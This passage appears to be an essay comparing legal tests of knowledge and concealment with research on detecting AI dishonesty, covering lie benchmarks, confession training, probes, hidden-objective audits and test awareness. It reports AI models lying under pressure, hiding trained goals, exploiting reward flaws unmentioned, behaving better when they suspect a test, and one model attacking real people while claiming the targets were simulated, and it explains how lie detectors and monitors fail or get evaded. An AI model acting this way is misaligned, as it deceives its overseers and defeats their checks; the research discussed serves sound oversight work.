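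- The system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them.
- The system makes no mistakes about what it directly observes.
- In training, the system always gives the answer with the highest expected reward.
- The training method is indifferent among all systems that do so.

One encouraging result is that if a system is capable enough and has enough information, its best guesses are always correct, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers then also rewards honest ones.

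If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, a fully capable system will learn to copy them, since this earns the most reward. Random mistakes do less damage because the system can't anticipate them.

The impossibility theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. Suppose an engineer labels 10,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty and gets every label right. A system could learn to say whether code is correct, or to say what the engineer would say. Both goals lead to the same answers on these 10,000 pieces, so a system with either goal gets a perfect score. A training method that doesn't favor one perfect-scoring system over another may therefore produce either one.

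When code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, a system that has learned to predict the engineer answers "correct", even though its own model assigns "faulty" a higher probability. The proof shows that if the evaluator would be wrong in even one situation outside the training data, and the training method is indifferent, no feedback that depends only on the system's behavior can guarantee an honest system.

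The theorem shows that training *may* produce a dishonest system, not how often it will. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, so they might favor honesty if translating is simpler than simulating a person, and dishonesty if simulating is simpler. The result also doesn't cover feedback based on what happens inside the model. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of these internal workings, to provide such feedback, but do not offer a solution. Someone would still have to show that an interpretability tool reads what the system represents, including when people don't know the answer.

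The problem is harder without the first assumption, because if a system's concepts do not match human ones, it may be unclear what would count as an honest answer to a human question.

Friedl and colleagues also explain why the usual methods of getting people to reveal information do not solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks the chance of rain is 70% and announces a probability *q*. The forecaster pays a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if it rains and *q*² if it does not. The expected penalty is

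0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*²

which is smallest when *q* is 0.7, so honesty costs the forecaster least. This works because the forecaster already wants to avoid the penalty and everyone will later see whether it rained. Legal sanctions rely on existing interests in the same way. A fine for silence deters a seller who already wants money. Training, by contrast, shapes what the system pursues, and developers want it to stay honest later, when nobody rewards or penalizes its answers.

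### Truthfulness as an easier standard

Evans and colleagues argued in 2021 that standards for AI should focus on truthfulness because honesty is hard to verify. They also identified a loophole in honesty called strategic delusion. A company could train an AI sales assistant to internally represent the company's products as the best on the market. The assistant would then recommend them honestly, but customers would be no better off than if it had lied. Glaxo benefited from a similar arrangement when its inventor knew nothing about the secret process.

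Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have recognized this. This standard resembles constructive knowledge, and it is less severe than a strict rule because it excuses errors the system could not have avoided. They also proposed institutions to assess AI systems before and after release, and warned that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda.

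In an online discussion of the proposal by Evans and colleagues, some readers doubted that anyone could run such institutions fairly. One objected that fact-checkers have wide discretion over which claims to check and how strictly to read them, so they might take one politician's "no cases" literally and read another's as "very few cases". Evans and colleagues suggested several evaluators, or decentralized ones modeled on Wikipedia or prediction markets, but another commenter found this too optimistic. *Truthfulness standards and credibility* accepts that some research on truthfulness is worthwhile but questions whether it is a good use of researchers' time.

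A system can also mislead people with true statements, as the Canadian snow-clearing case showed. A standard that checks one sentence at a time would miss this.

Truthfulness loses most of its advantage over honesty when a system reports on its internal states. The statement "I am 90% confident" is true only if the system is 90% confident, so an examiner checking it must look for the same hidden fact that makes honesty hard to verify. Comparing many such statements with outcomes would show whether the system's stated confidence is reliable on average, but not whether it reported its actual confidence in any one case. Truthfulness remains easier to check for statements about what a system has done, such as "I ran the tests", because actions usually leave records.

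### Does a model have beliefs to report?

Philosophers don't agree on what a belief is. Some look for an internal state that represents a claim as true, while others look for a pattern of behavior, such as taking an umbrella when rain seems likely. Friedl and colleagues use "belief" in its everyday sense and don't claim that AI systems are conscious. Critics worry that the word encourages people to treat software as human.

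The disagreement matters in practice when a model gives conflicting answers. For example, it might tell a cheerful user that a program works and a skeptical user that it fails. Its behavior then supports both beliefs, and looking inside the model may not show which one it holds if there are separate traces of each answer. In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed that an internal state should count as belief-like only if it is reasonably accurate, is coherent with the model's other such states, works the same way across subjects, and affects what the model does. A model could meet these conditions for some subjects and not others, so it may have beliefs about arithmetic but nothing definite enough to report about its own motives.

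The British Insurance Act specifies whose knowledge counts as a company's, without settling whether a company has a mind. Developers could likewise define when an AI system "knows" something. They might count any fact in the text it has received, any fact shown to affect its actions, or any fact researchers can read from its internal activity.

The easiest test of what an AI system knows is to count everything it has received, but this would include facts that had no effect on it, such as a line buried in a huge file. The US Supreme Court faced the human version of this problem when Intel sent an employee documents that he did not read. Counting only facts that affected the system's actions avoids the problem but misses facts that the system has registered and not yet used. Reading the system's internal activity could in principle find those facts, if the method is reliable.

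The stipulation also has to deal with uncertainty. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, a system that is 60% sure a program works can honestly say that it works without mentioning the other 40%. Combining answers causes further trouble. Suppose a system thinks that each of 200 tests has an independent 99.5% chance of passing. If someone asks about the tests one at a time, the honest answer each time is "it will pass". But the chance that all of them pass is

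0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the honest answer to "will they all pass?" is no. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a best guess is only one way to define an honest answer, and that one could ask for probabilities instead. A duty to report risks would need to do that.

### Where courts look for an algorithm's knowledge

Singapore's highest court had to decide what a trading program "knew" in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's outside price data. B2C2's program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, to customers whose positions the exchange was automatically closing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

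Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 could not enforce a contract if it knew of the mistake. But no human at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened. The majority of the court therefore asked whether the programmer, Maxime Boonen, had expected, from the time he wrote the program until the trades, that only someone making a mistake would accept such prices, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. It found that he had not, and B2C2 won on the contract. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have thought, and he considered the error obvious.

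The majority's approach suited B2C2's program, which did only what Boonen's instructions required. The trial judge had left open how courts should treat more autonomous systems. The engineers who train a modern coding agent have no opinion about whether a particular test will fail on a customer's computer months later, so a court that looked for the programmer's knowledge would usually find none.

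In a 2025 paper, *AI and the Law*, the Law Commission of England and Wales discussed the possibility that nobody is liable for a harm when liability depends on knowledge or intention that no human had. The paper raises the option of giving some AI systems legal personality, so that they could be liable themselves, but does not recommend it. Legal personality would let people sue the system, but it would not show what the system knew.

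In a 2024 essay, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because current AI systems lack human-like intentions, the law should hold them to objective standards instead of trying to determine what they intended. It should also make the people who design, deploy and use them responsible. A court could presume that a system intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether those people took reasonable care.

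Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal didn't need to know what the chatbot represented internally. Asking whether a company took reasonable care works for ordinary mistakes, but it gives developers no way to distinguish a misinformed system from one that conceals what it represents. Concealment is more worrying because it may also defeat their other checks.

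### Duties on developers

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to AI systems. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, then asks when the agent must report back or seek consent. A human agent in that position would owe the user duties of loyalty and disclosure. But Kolt doubts that the usual ways of enforcing these duties will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

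Others would place fiduciary duties on the developer. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, notes that conversational AI systems currently owe their users no such duty, and argues that systems designed to act like trusted advisers should meet the same standards as those advisers. For example, a chatbot whose owner takes money from payday lenders would have to disclose this before advising on loans. Erickson argues that the duty can rest on the companies that build and deploy these systems, in answer to the possible objection that a chatbot is a tool and nobody expects loyalty from a tool.

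Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, thinks a developer takes on fiduciary duties by designing an assistant that invites people to rely on it over a long period. The duty of care then requires the developer to investigate. A developer who could detect that long conversations are gradually harming some users, but does not look, is in breach even if the harm was unavoidable. Developers who say that monitoring is too expensive should let independent reviewers check the claim. Lange concedes that this obligation also gives developers more power over users, because developers have to watch users more closely.

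Under Lange's approach, a court would ask what the developer knew or should have discovered, and could look for the answer in emails and test results. But fiduciary duties may not suit companies that profit from keeping users engaged. Lange thinks such a company must stop the activity that creates the conflict of interest if it can't keep its commercial interest from influencing how the assistant treats users.

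California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers must also not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

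The exemption therefore combines a subjective and an objective test. Suppose a large developer wrongly announces that it monitors all its internal AI agents, as its framework requires. If its managers knew about a gap, they did not act in good faith. If they sincerely believed the announcement but nobody had checked, they acted in good faith but not reasonably. If they checked carefully but a faulty tool gave them wrong results, the exemption should protect the company. The rule covers the developer's statements, so a model that misreports its own goals does not break it. But a developer that publicly repeated the model's assurances without testing them might struggle to show that it acted reasonably.

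### OpenAI's rules for its models

Developers also write rules for their models. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, which includes honesty and transparency among five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that these mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The rule treats all three alike, but outsiders can often check what a model does against records and have more difficulty checking what it knows or how uncertain it is.

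The new version also contains duties to volunteer information. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), models should support human oversight, make their actions easy to follow, and report any evidence that they are misaligned or that someone has compromised the oversight. They must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. Mowshowitz welcomes the section on oversight but complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they do little to show a model what to do in hard cases.

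These rules specify what models should do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### One failed test

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to repair a payment system and run its 200 tests. The agent reports that all tests pass, but one fails. Whether the agent has broken its duty depends on the rule and on how the false report came about. Here the duty to check requires the agent to run every test after its last change and report the result it gets.

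| What happened | Actual knowledge | Actual knowledge or wilful blindness | Duty to check | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent registered the failure and reported a pass | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| It strongly suspected that one test would fail and left it out to avoid finding out | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| It left out the test by oversight | No breach | No breach | Breach | Breach |
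| It ran every test, but a faulty tool showed 200 passes | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach |

To prove **actual knowledge**, an examiner needs evidence that the agent represented the failure when it wrote the report. A log can show that the agent received the message "1 failed", but the message may have had no effect on it. The evidence is stronger if the agent then rewrote the failing test or mentioned the failure in its working notes, and a reliable reading of its internal activity would be stronger still.

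**Wilful blindness** requires evidence of both a strong suspicion and deliberate avoidance. An examiner can run an AI agent through the same situation many times, which no court could do with John Sham. Suppose the agent skips a test in 40 of 100 runs when its instructions hint that the test will fail, and in 2 of 100 when they do not. The hint clearly affects the choice, but the agent might be skipping the test because it takes the hint to mean that the test itself is broken. The examiner would have to vary the hint to rule this out.

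A record of the agent's commands is usually enough to tell whether the agent met its **duty to check**. It shows whether the agent ran all 200 tests after its last change and what the results were. But someone has to define an adequate check, and an agent could satisfy a careless definition by weakening the tests until they pass.

The **strict rule** is the easiest to enforce because the examiner only has to run the tests independently and compare the results with the report. But it blames the agent for errors caused by a faulty tool, and it doesn't catch an agent that reports 200 passing tests without running them if all 200 happen to pass. It can also contradict a truthful report when tests fail at random. If a test fails once in ten runs and the agent truthfully reports a failure, an independent run will contradict the report 90% of the time.

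A workable specification could combine these rules, using the four parts of a knowledge-dependent duty:

- **Trigger:** a test failed, the agent did not run a test after its last change, or it represents more than a 5% chance that a test result is wrong. What any helper agent received counts too, so that the agent cannot stay ignorant by delegating.
- **Required act:** the agent states how many tests it ran, passed, failed and left out, attaches the original output, and corrects the report if it learns more.
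- **Proof:** the examiner reruns the tests and inspects the record of commands. The examiner needs evidence of what the agent represented only to enforce the 5% threshold or to show deliberate concealment.
- **Sanction:** the programmer rejects any work with a false report. If there is evidence of concealment, the developer withdraws the agent and investigates how training produced it.

The 5% threshold is an illustration, and a payment system might need a lower one. The agent's motive would be irrelevant. Even if the agent represented the failure as trivial and the programmer as better off not hearing about it, that would not excuse concealing it, just as Francesco Costa's belief that his colleagues would thank him did not excuse his concealment.

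The sanction differs most from its legal counterpart. A graded penalty can make an insurance customer more careful, because the customer already wants to keep the cover. If developers penalize an agent in training each time an examiner catches a false report, the agent may learn to report its failures, or to report only those the examiner would find.

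## Checking whether an AI system reports what it knows

Researchers check whether an agent is hiding failures by examining its other statements, its confessions, its written reasoning and its internal activity. Courts use rough equivalents of most of these.

### Statements made under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what language models say under pressure with what they say otherwise, much as the SuperValu jurors compared testimony with emails. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example by asking for a press statement that would look better with another figure. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times and treat consistent answers as the model's belief. A second model turns each reply into a definite claim.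 If the claim made under pressure contradicts the belief, the researchers count it as a lie.

The test therefore measures honesty separately from accuracy. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to be less honest. Lie rates for ten well-known models ranged from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

Newer models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives Claude Mythos Preview an honesty score of 95.4%, matching the best earlier Claude models. Researchers can also raise the scores of existing models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.6% to 81.2% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it generated text.

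A low lie rate can have causes other than honesty. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports a training method that halved two models' lies about facts. Another version of the method also produced low lie rates on one of the models, but 32% of that model's reasoning under pressure never ended, and about a tenth of its replies answered a question it had invented.

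A model can also keep its lie rate down by dodging questions, because MASK does not count evasion as lying, whereas a court might draw an adverse inference from a party's refusal to answer. MASK also deliberately leaves out lies of omission. With both exclusions, it would miss much of what Callow's customers did. The automated judge adds further error, since it agreed with human labels in only 86.4% of the cases that Ren and colleagues checked. If later judges are no better, their 13.6% error rate is about three times the 4.6% lie rate of a model that scores 95.4%.

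The hardest problem is that a neutral question reveals a model's belief only if the model has no reason to lie when answering. A model that conceals a goal whenever anyone asks about it will give the same false answer with and without pressure, so it will pass the test.

### Rewarding confessions

In December 2025 OpenAI published a method for training a model to confess. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on the confession's honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. If a model cheats on a coding task and then admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets another for the admission.

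OpenAI's method doesn't penalize an AI model for the misbehavior it confesses, which is more generous than a reduced fine. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a factory that could confess without penalty would dump as much waste as it liked. OpenAI's method accepts this drawback because the confession is meant to reveal misbehavior, and developers have to discourage the misbehavior by other means. The method also needs an equivalent of the factory inspectors to judge whether each confession is honest, and this judge can only teach the AI model to admit misbehavior that the judge can recognize.

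OpenAI reported that its model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases across tests designed to provoke misbehavior. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about a fifth of its misbehavior.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes putting the honest reporter in an add-on that developers switch off while the model does its ordinary work. Training the reporter therefore cannot damage the model's performance, but it also cannot make the model itself more honest. The paper also describes earlier work in which models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions became more willing to admit hidden objectives. This result is encouraging because developers can check the answers to simple questions.

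Other results are less consistent. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studied confessions using 14 models with planted quirks and a technique that trains one model to imitate another. Confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model trained to imitate a harmless teacher also "confessed" to specific, sinister-sounding goals that nobody had planted. Most American courts will not convict on a confession without some independent evidence of the crime, and the same caution seems sensible for confessions by AI models.

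Censored models give researchers a ready-made test, because their developers have already trained them to withhold or distort information. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), researchers asked such models whether their own answers were truthful. The best way of asking differed from model to model, so the researchers chose it separately for each one. An examiner facing an unfamiliar model with an unknown secret cannot tune the question this way.

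### Asking a model about itself

A confession is useful only if the model has access to the relevant fact about itself. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models have such access by planting concepts in them. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a model, added that pattern while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never claimed to notice one when he had planted nothing. Its reports were therefore informative, but the lack of a report was only weak evidence that nothing had been planted.

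In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also planted the matching concept in the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model's answers therefore drew partly on its internal state, but they could still be false even when it wasn't concealing anything.

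Courts can question witnesses about facts the court can establish independently, and then decide how far to trust the rest of their testimony. This is the closest a court can come to planting a thought in a witness and checking whether the witness reports it.

Models are worse at predicting their own conduct. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in described situations and compared the answers with their actual behavior. The correlation was 0.04 for direct questions and 0.22 when models chose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behavior. When the questions were about AI assistants in general, the correlation was 0.16, which suggests that most of the models' predictive accuracy came from general knowledge about AI. The direct answers also understated harmful behavior. An examiner cannot tell from these numbers how much of the understatement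 is concealment and how much is ignorance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. It reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning includes what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favored one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

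Employment lawyers look for a similar mismatch between stated and actual reasons when they argue that an employer's explanation for firing someone was a pretext. In Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing, the company said it fired a supervisor for poor record-keeping, and jurors had to infer whether it would have kept a younger man. Chen and colleagues could remove the hint from the model's prompt and check whether its answer changed.

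Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that let them earn rewards without doing the work. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Anthropic says the written reasoning of its later model Claude Opus 4.8 is "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This helps predict what the model will do next, but it is a weaker claim than saying the reasoning gives the true cause of that behavior. Mythos 5's reasoning is also denser than that of earlier models and harder for people to interpret.

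An AI system's written reasoning is as useful a source of evidence as a company's internal emails only while developers don't reward the system for reasoning that looks innocent. Such rewards can train the system to leave out incriminating reasoning, much as executives who have been through a lawsuit learn to discuss sensitive matters by phone instead of in writing.

### Probes and translators

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small program trained on examples to recognize patterns of activation that accompany lies. Like their legal counterparts, the polygraph and the brain scan, probes have so far produced good results in simple experiments and doubtful ones elsewhere.

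In *Did you lie?* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving tested four lie detectors on 31 models instructed to lie about trivia. All four worked better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to conceal something without being told to. For example, one model believes that its user is a woman. It chooses the feminine form when the user asks it to translate "I was very pleased" into French, but when the user asks whether it knows her gender, it reasons that it does and should deny it, and then denies it.

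The table shows how three of the detectors did on each kind of lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
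| Unrelated questions | The model's leanings on 50 irrelevant yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, another model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This score overstates how well it detects lies, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also found a calibration error in the published code for the Apollo probe. The probe's developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but the corrected figure was 73.2%.

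Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weaker and a stronger hope for lie detectors. The weaker hope, that detectors will help auditors decide where to look, remains plausible. The stronger is that they will justify confident claims about what a model believes, and current methods are far from doing that. Lawyers draw a similar line between grounds for opening an investigation and proof at trial. Because most models will presumably be honest about most things, false alarms would be a serious problem even for a much better detector.

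*Telling FIBS* (2026) is more optimistic about probes, describing them as effective against sabotage and against deception that models do not put into words. Some of its data comes from models that learned to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the prompt contains a trigger, such as a man's first name. Whether those wrong answers are lies is disputed. The models answer correctly without the trigger, so in some sense they know the truth. But Cooney and colleagues would call an answer a lie only if the model also knows, as it answers, that the answer is false, and these models may have learned only a reflex.

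When a model plays a character, a test for lying must specify whether the model's belief or the character's counts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the model's "default belief", defined as what it says in five replies out of five as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. A model playing a flat-earther therefore counts as lying when it denies that the earth is round. This definition settles whose belief counts, much as the Insurance Act settles whose knowledge counts as a company's. The study identifies role-play as one reason existing detectors fail.

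Newer tools translate a model's activations into sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations, and found that these oracles matched or beat the best existing tools on auditing tests. But *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct.

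Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that needs no labeled examples of lies. One copy of a model writes an explanation of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the explanation has to contain information about the activation.

However, an explanation does not have to be true in every detail. The explanations sometimes mention phrases that were never in the text, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that these inventions do not become rarer with training. Anyone can catch an invented phrase by checking the text, but an invented motive is much harder to catch. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of an explanation that claims a baking recipe is about dogs. This is probably wrong, but the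 paper does not call it false, because nobody knows what the model was computing. The Sixth Circuit excluded Lorne Semrau's brain scans partly because nobody knew their error rate outside the laboratory, and the same objection applies to using these explanations as proof. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in them and tries to confirm findings by other methods.

### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can test a whole investigation by hiding something and seeing whether investigators find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever its scoring system supposedly favored, including odd things such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this objective. Four teams tried to discover it. The three with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Shareholders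 suing a company are in much the same position as the fourth team until discovery gives them access to internal records.

The same kind of game is harder without the training data, which often reveals the objective. Anthropic repeated it in 2026 with a small Claude model. Auditors who had activation translations but no training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Even with the translations, at least 85% of the audits failed, even though the model's motive showed up in dozens of odd habits.

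In 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues studied smaller secrets by training models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. They compared ways of extracting the fact, and one of the most effective was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. Cooney and colleagues later gave these models new tasks where gender mattered, and the model trained to believe that its user was a woman assumed a man 23% of the time. Some of its denials may therefore have been closer to confusion than to lying, so a detector's results on such models are hard to interpret. In the newer models that Cooney and colleagues trained, the planted belief about gender showed up in 60% to 78% of comparable tasks.

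### Training with an imperfect detector

Developers who have a lie detector might use it in training. In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave studied this by letting an imperfect detector influence how a model's answers were scored. Some models became honest, while others kept lying in ways the detector missed. The result depended on how many lies the detector caught and how far training let the model drift from its original behavior.

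A detector's average accuracy can mislead. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.3, an undetected lie scores 1, and a detected lie scores −1. If the detector catches 80% of lies overall, lying scores −0.6 on average, and honesty appears to be the better strategy. But if it catches only 20% of one kind of lie, that kind scores 0.6 on average, twice as much as honesty. Training tries many answers and reinforces the high-scoring ones, so it may well find that kind of lie.

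Developers can also change the reward for honesty. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a bluff receives a reward of *b*, and an honest attempt receives *r* if it succeeds, which happens with probability *p*. Honesty has the higher expected reward when *p* is greater than *b*/*r*. One model began with *p* at 0.76, below the break-even point of about 0.81, and by step 80 of training only 29% of its answers were honest. As its skill improved, *p* rose to 0.85, and by step 100, 83% of its answers were honest. A similar model that had first trained with more generous rewards and a better checker stayed at least 89% honest after the rewards fell. These are small experiments with clear rules, but they suggest that a model that is bad at its task has a stronger incentive to bluff, and that a temporary reward for honesty can have lasting effects.

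### When the model recognizes the test

Starting in 2009, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on the road. AI models can also recognize tests, even if nobody programmed them to.

The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced the rate at which Fable 5.1 took the shortcut only from 57% to 53%, but reduced Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The blogger calls the findings tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work. A model that cheats 34% of the time has less than a 2% chance of getting through ten independent trials without cheating, while one that cheats 7% of the time has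 a 48% chance. Ten clean trials would therefore be strong evidence about Fable 5.1 but almost none about how Fable 5.2 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

Models do not always say when they suspect they are being tested. In a coding safety test, Anthropic's translations of Claude's activations showed signs that it suspected a test in 16% of trials, although it never said so. The translations showed the same signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. This is the best argument for reading activations even when the readings are unreliable, because questioning Claude would not have produced those figures.

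Test awareness is becoming more common in AI models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. Anthropic scores audit transcripts for internal signs that test awareness shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met this standard for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for not reporting how test awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

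Test awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is, so an examiner cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose improved its behavior, and telling it a false purpose made its behavior worse. For example, a model that thinks a safety test measures persistence may push past a restriction it would respect in real use.

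The claim that a situation is simulated can also serve as an excuse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Yet it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, if the researchers asked directly, that real people would be harmed. John Cheek's jurors faced a similar problem, and could treat the weakness of his reasons as evidence that he did not believe them. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise advise examiners to count such conduct as important evidence of a failure, whatever the model says about simulations.

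Because of these problems, developers do not rely on tests alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and real use, and audits that try to provoke misbehavior, and acknowledges that each falls short. Monitoring real use is like measuring Volkswagens' emissions on the road, but it can find only misbehavior that leaves a trace.

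### Where the legal comparison fails

In some ways, an AI examiner is in a far better position than a court. The examiner can copy the payment agent, restore the moment before it wrote its report, change one detail and run it a thousand times. A developer can also inspect every part of its own model, while defendants can refuse to testify and clients can keep their lawyers' advice private. But a thousand runs of one model are more like one witness answering a thousand times than a thousand witnesses, so a blind spot or a well-learned lie will appear in every run.

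The comparison with law misleads most on penalties, because a penalty in training changes the model itself instead of deterring it. Cundy and Gleave's results show that training against a lie detector can make a model more honest or better at evading the detector. Such training also creates a problem that law mostly avoids, because a clean reading from the detector may then mean only that the model has learned to pass it. Developers would do better to keep some detectors out of training and use them only for checking.

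An approach closer to ordinary deterrence is to threaten the model with a penalty, which requires no training. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) had models act as merchants competing for sales and tried six ways of telling them to be honest. Polite requests, strict orders and ethical appeals did little. Only a warning that described the penalty to the merchant's reputation cut fabrication substantially, and only in the stronger models. Even then, those models fabricated 43% to 48% of their claims under pressure to win, and the weaker models still fabricated more than 70% of the time. A model can evidently respond to a threatened penalty as a person might, but less reliably than legal enforcement would require.

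The last and most basic difference is that there is often no agreed fact about what an AI system believes against which to check a verdict. Courts make mistakes about what people knew, but some of these come to light later through a hidden memo or a DNA test, and jurors can draw on their own experience of knowing and forgetting things. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Proving such a belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test their detectors only on lies that some method can already expose, and they don't know the detectors' error rates on other lies.
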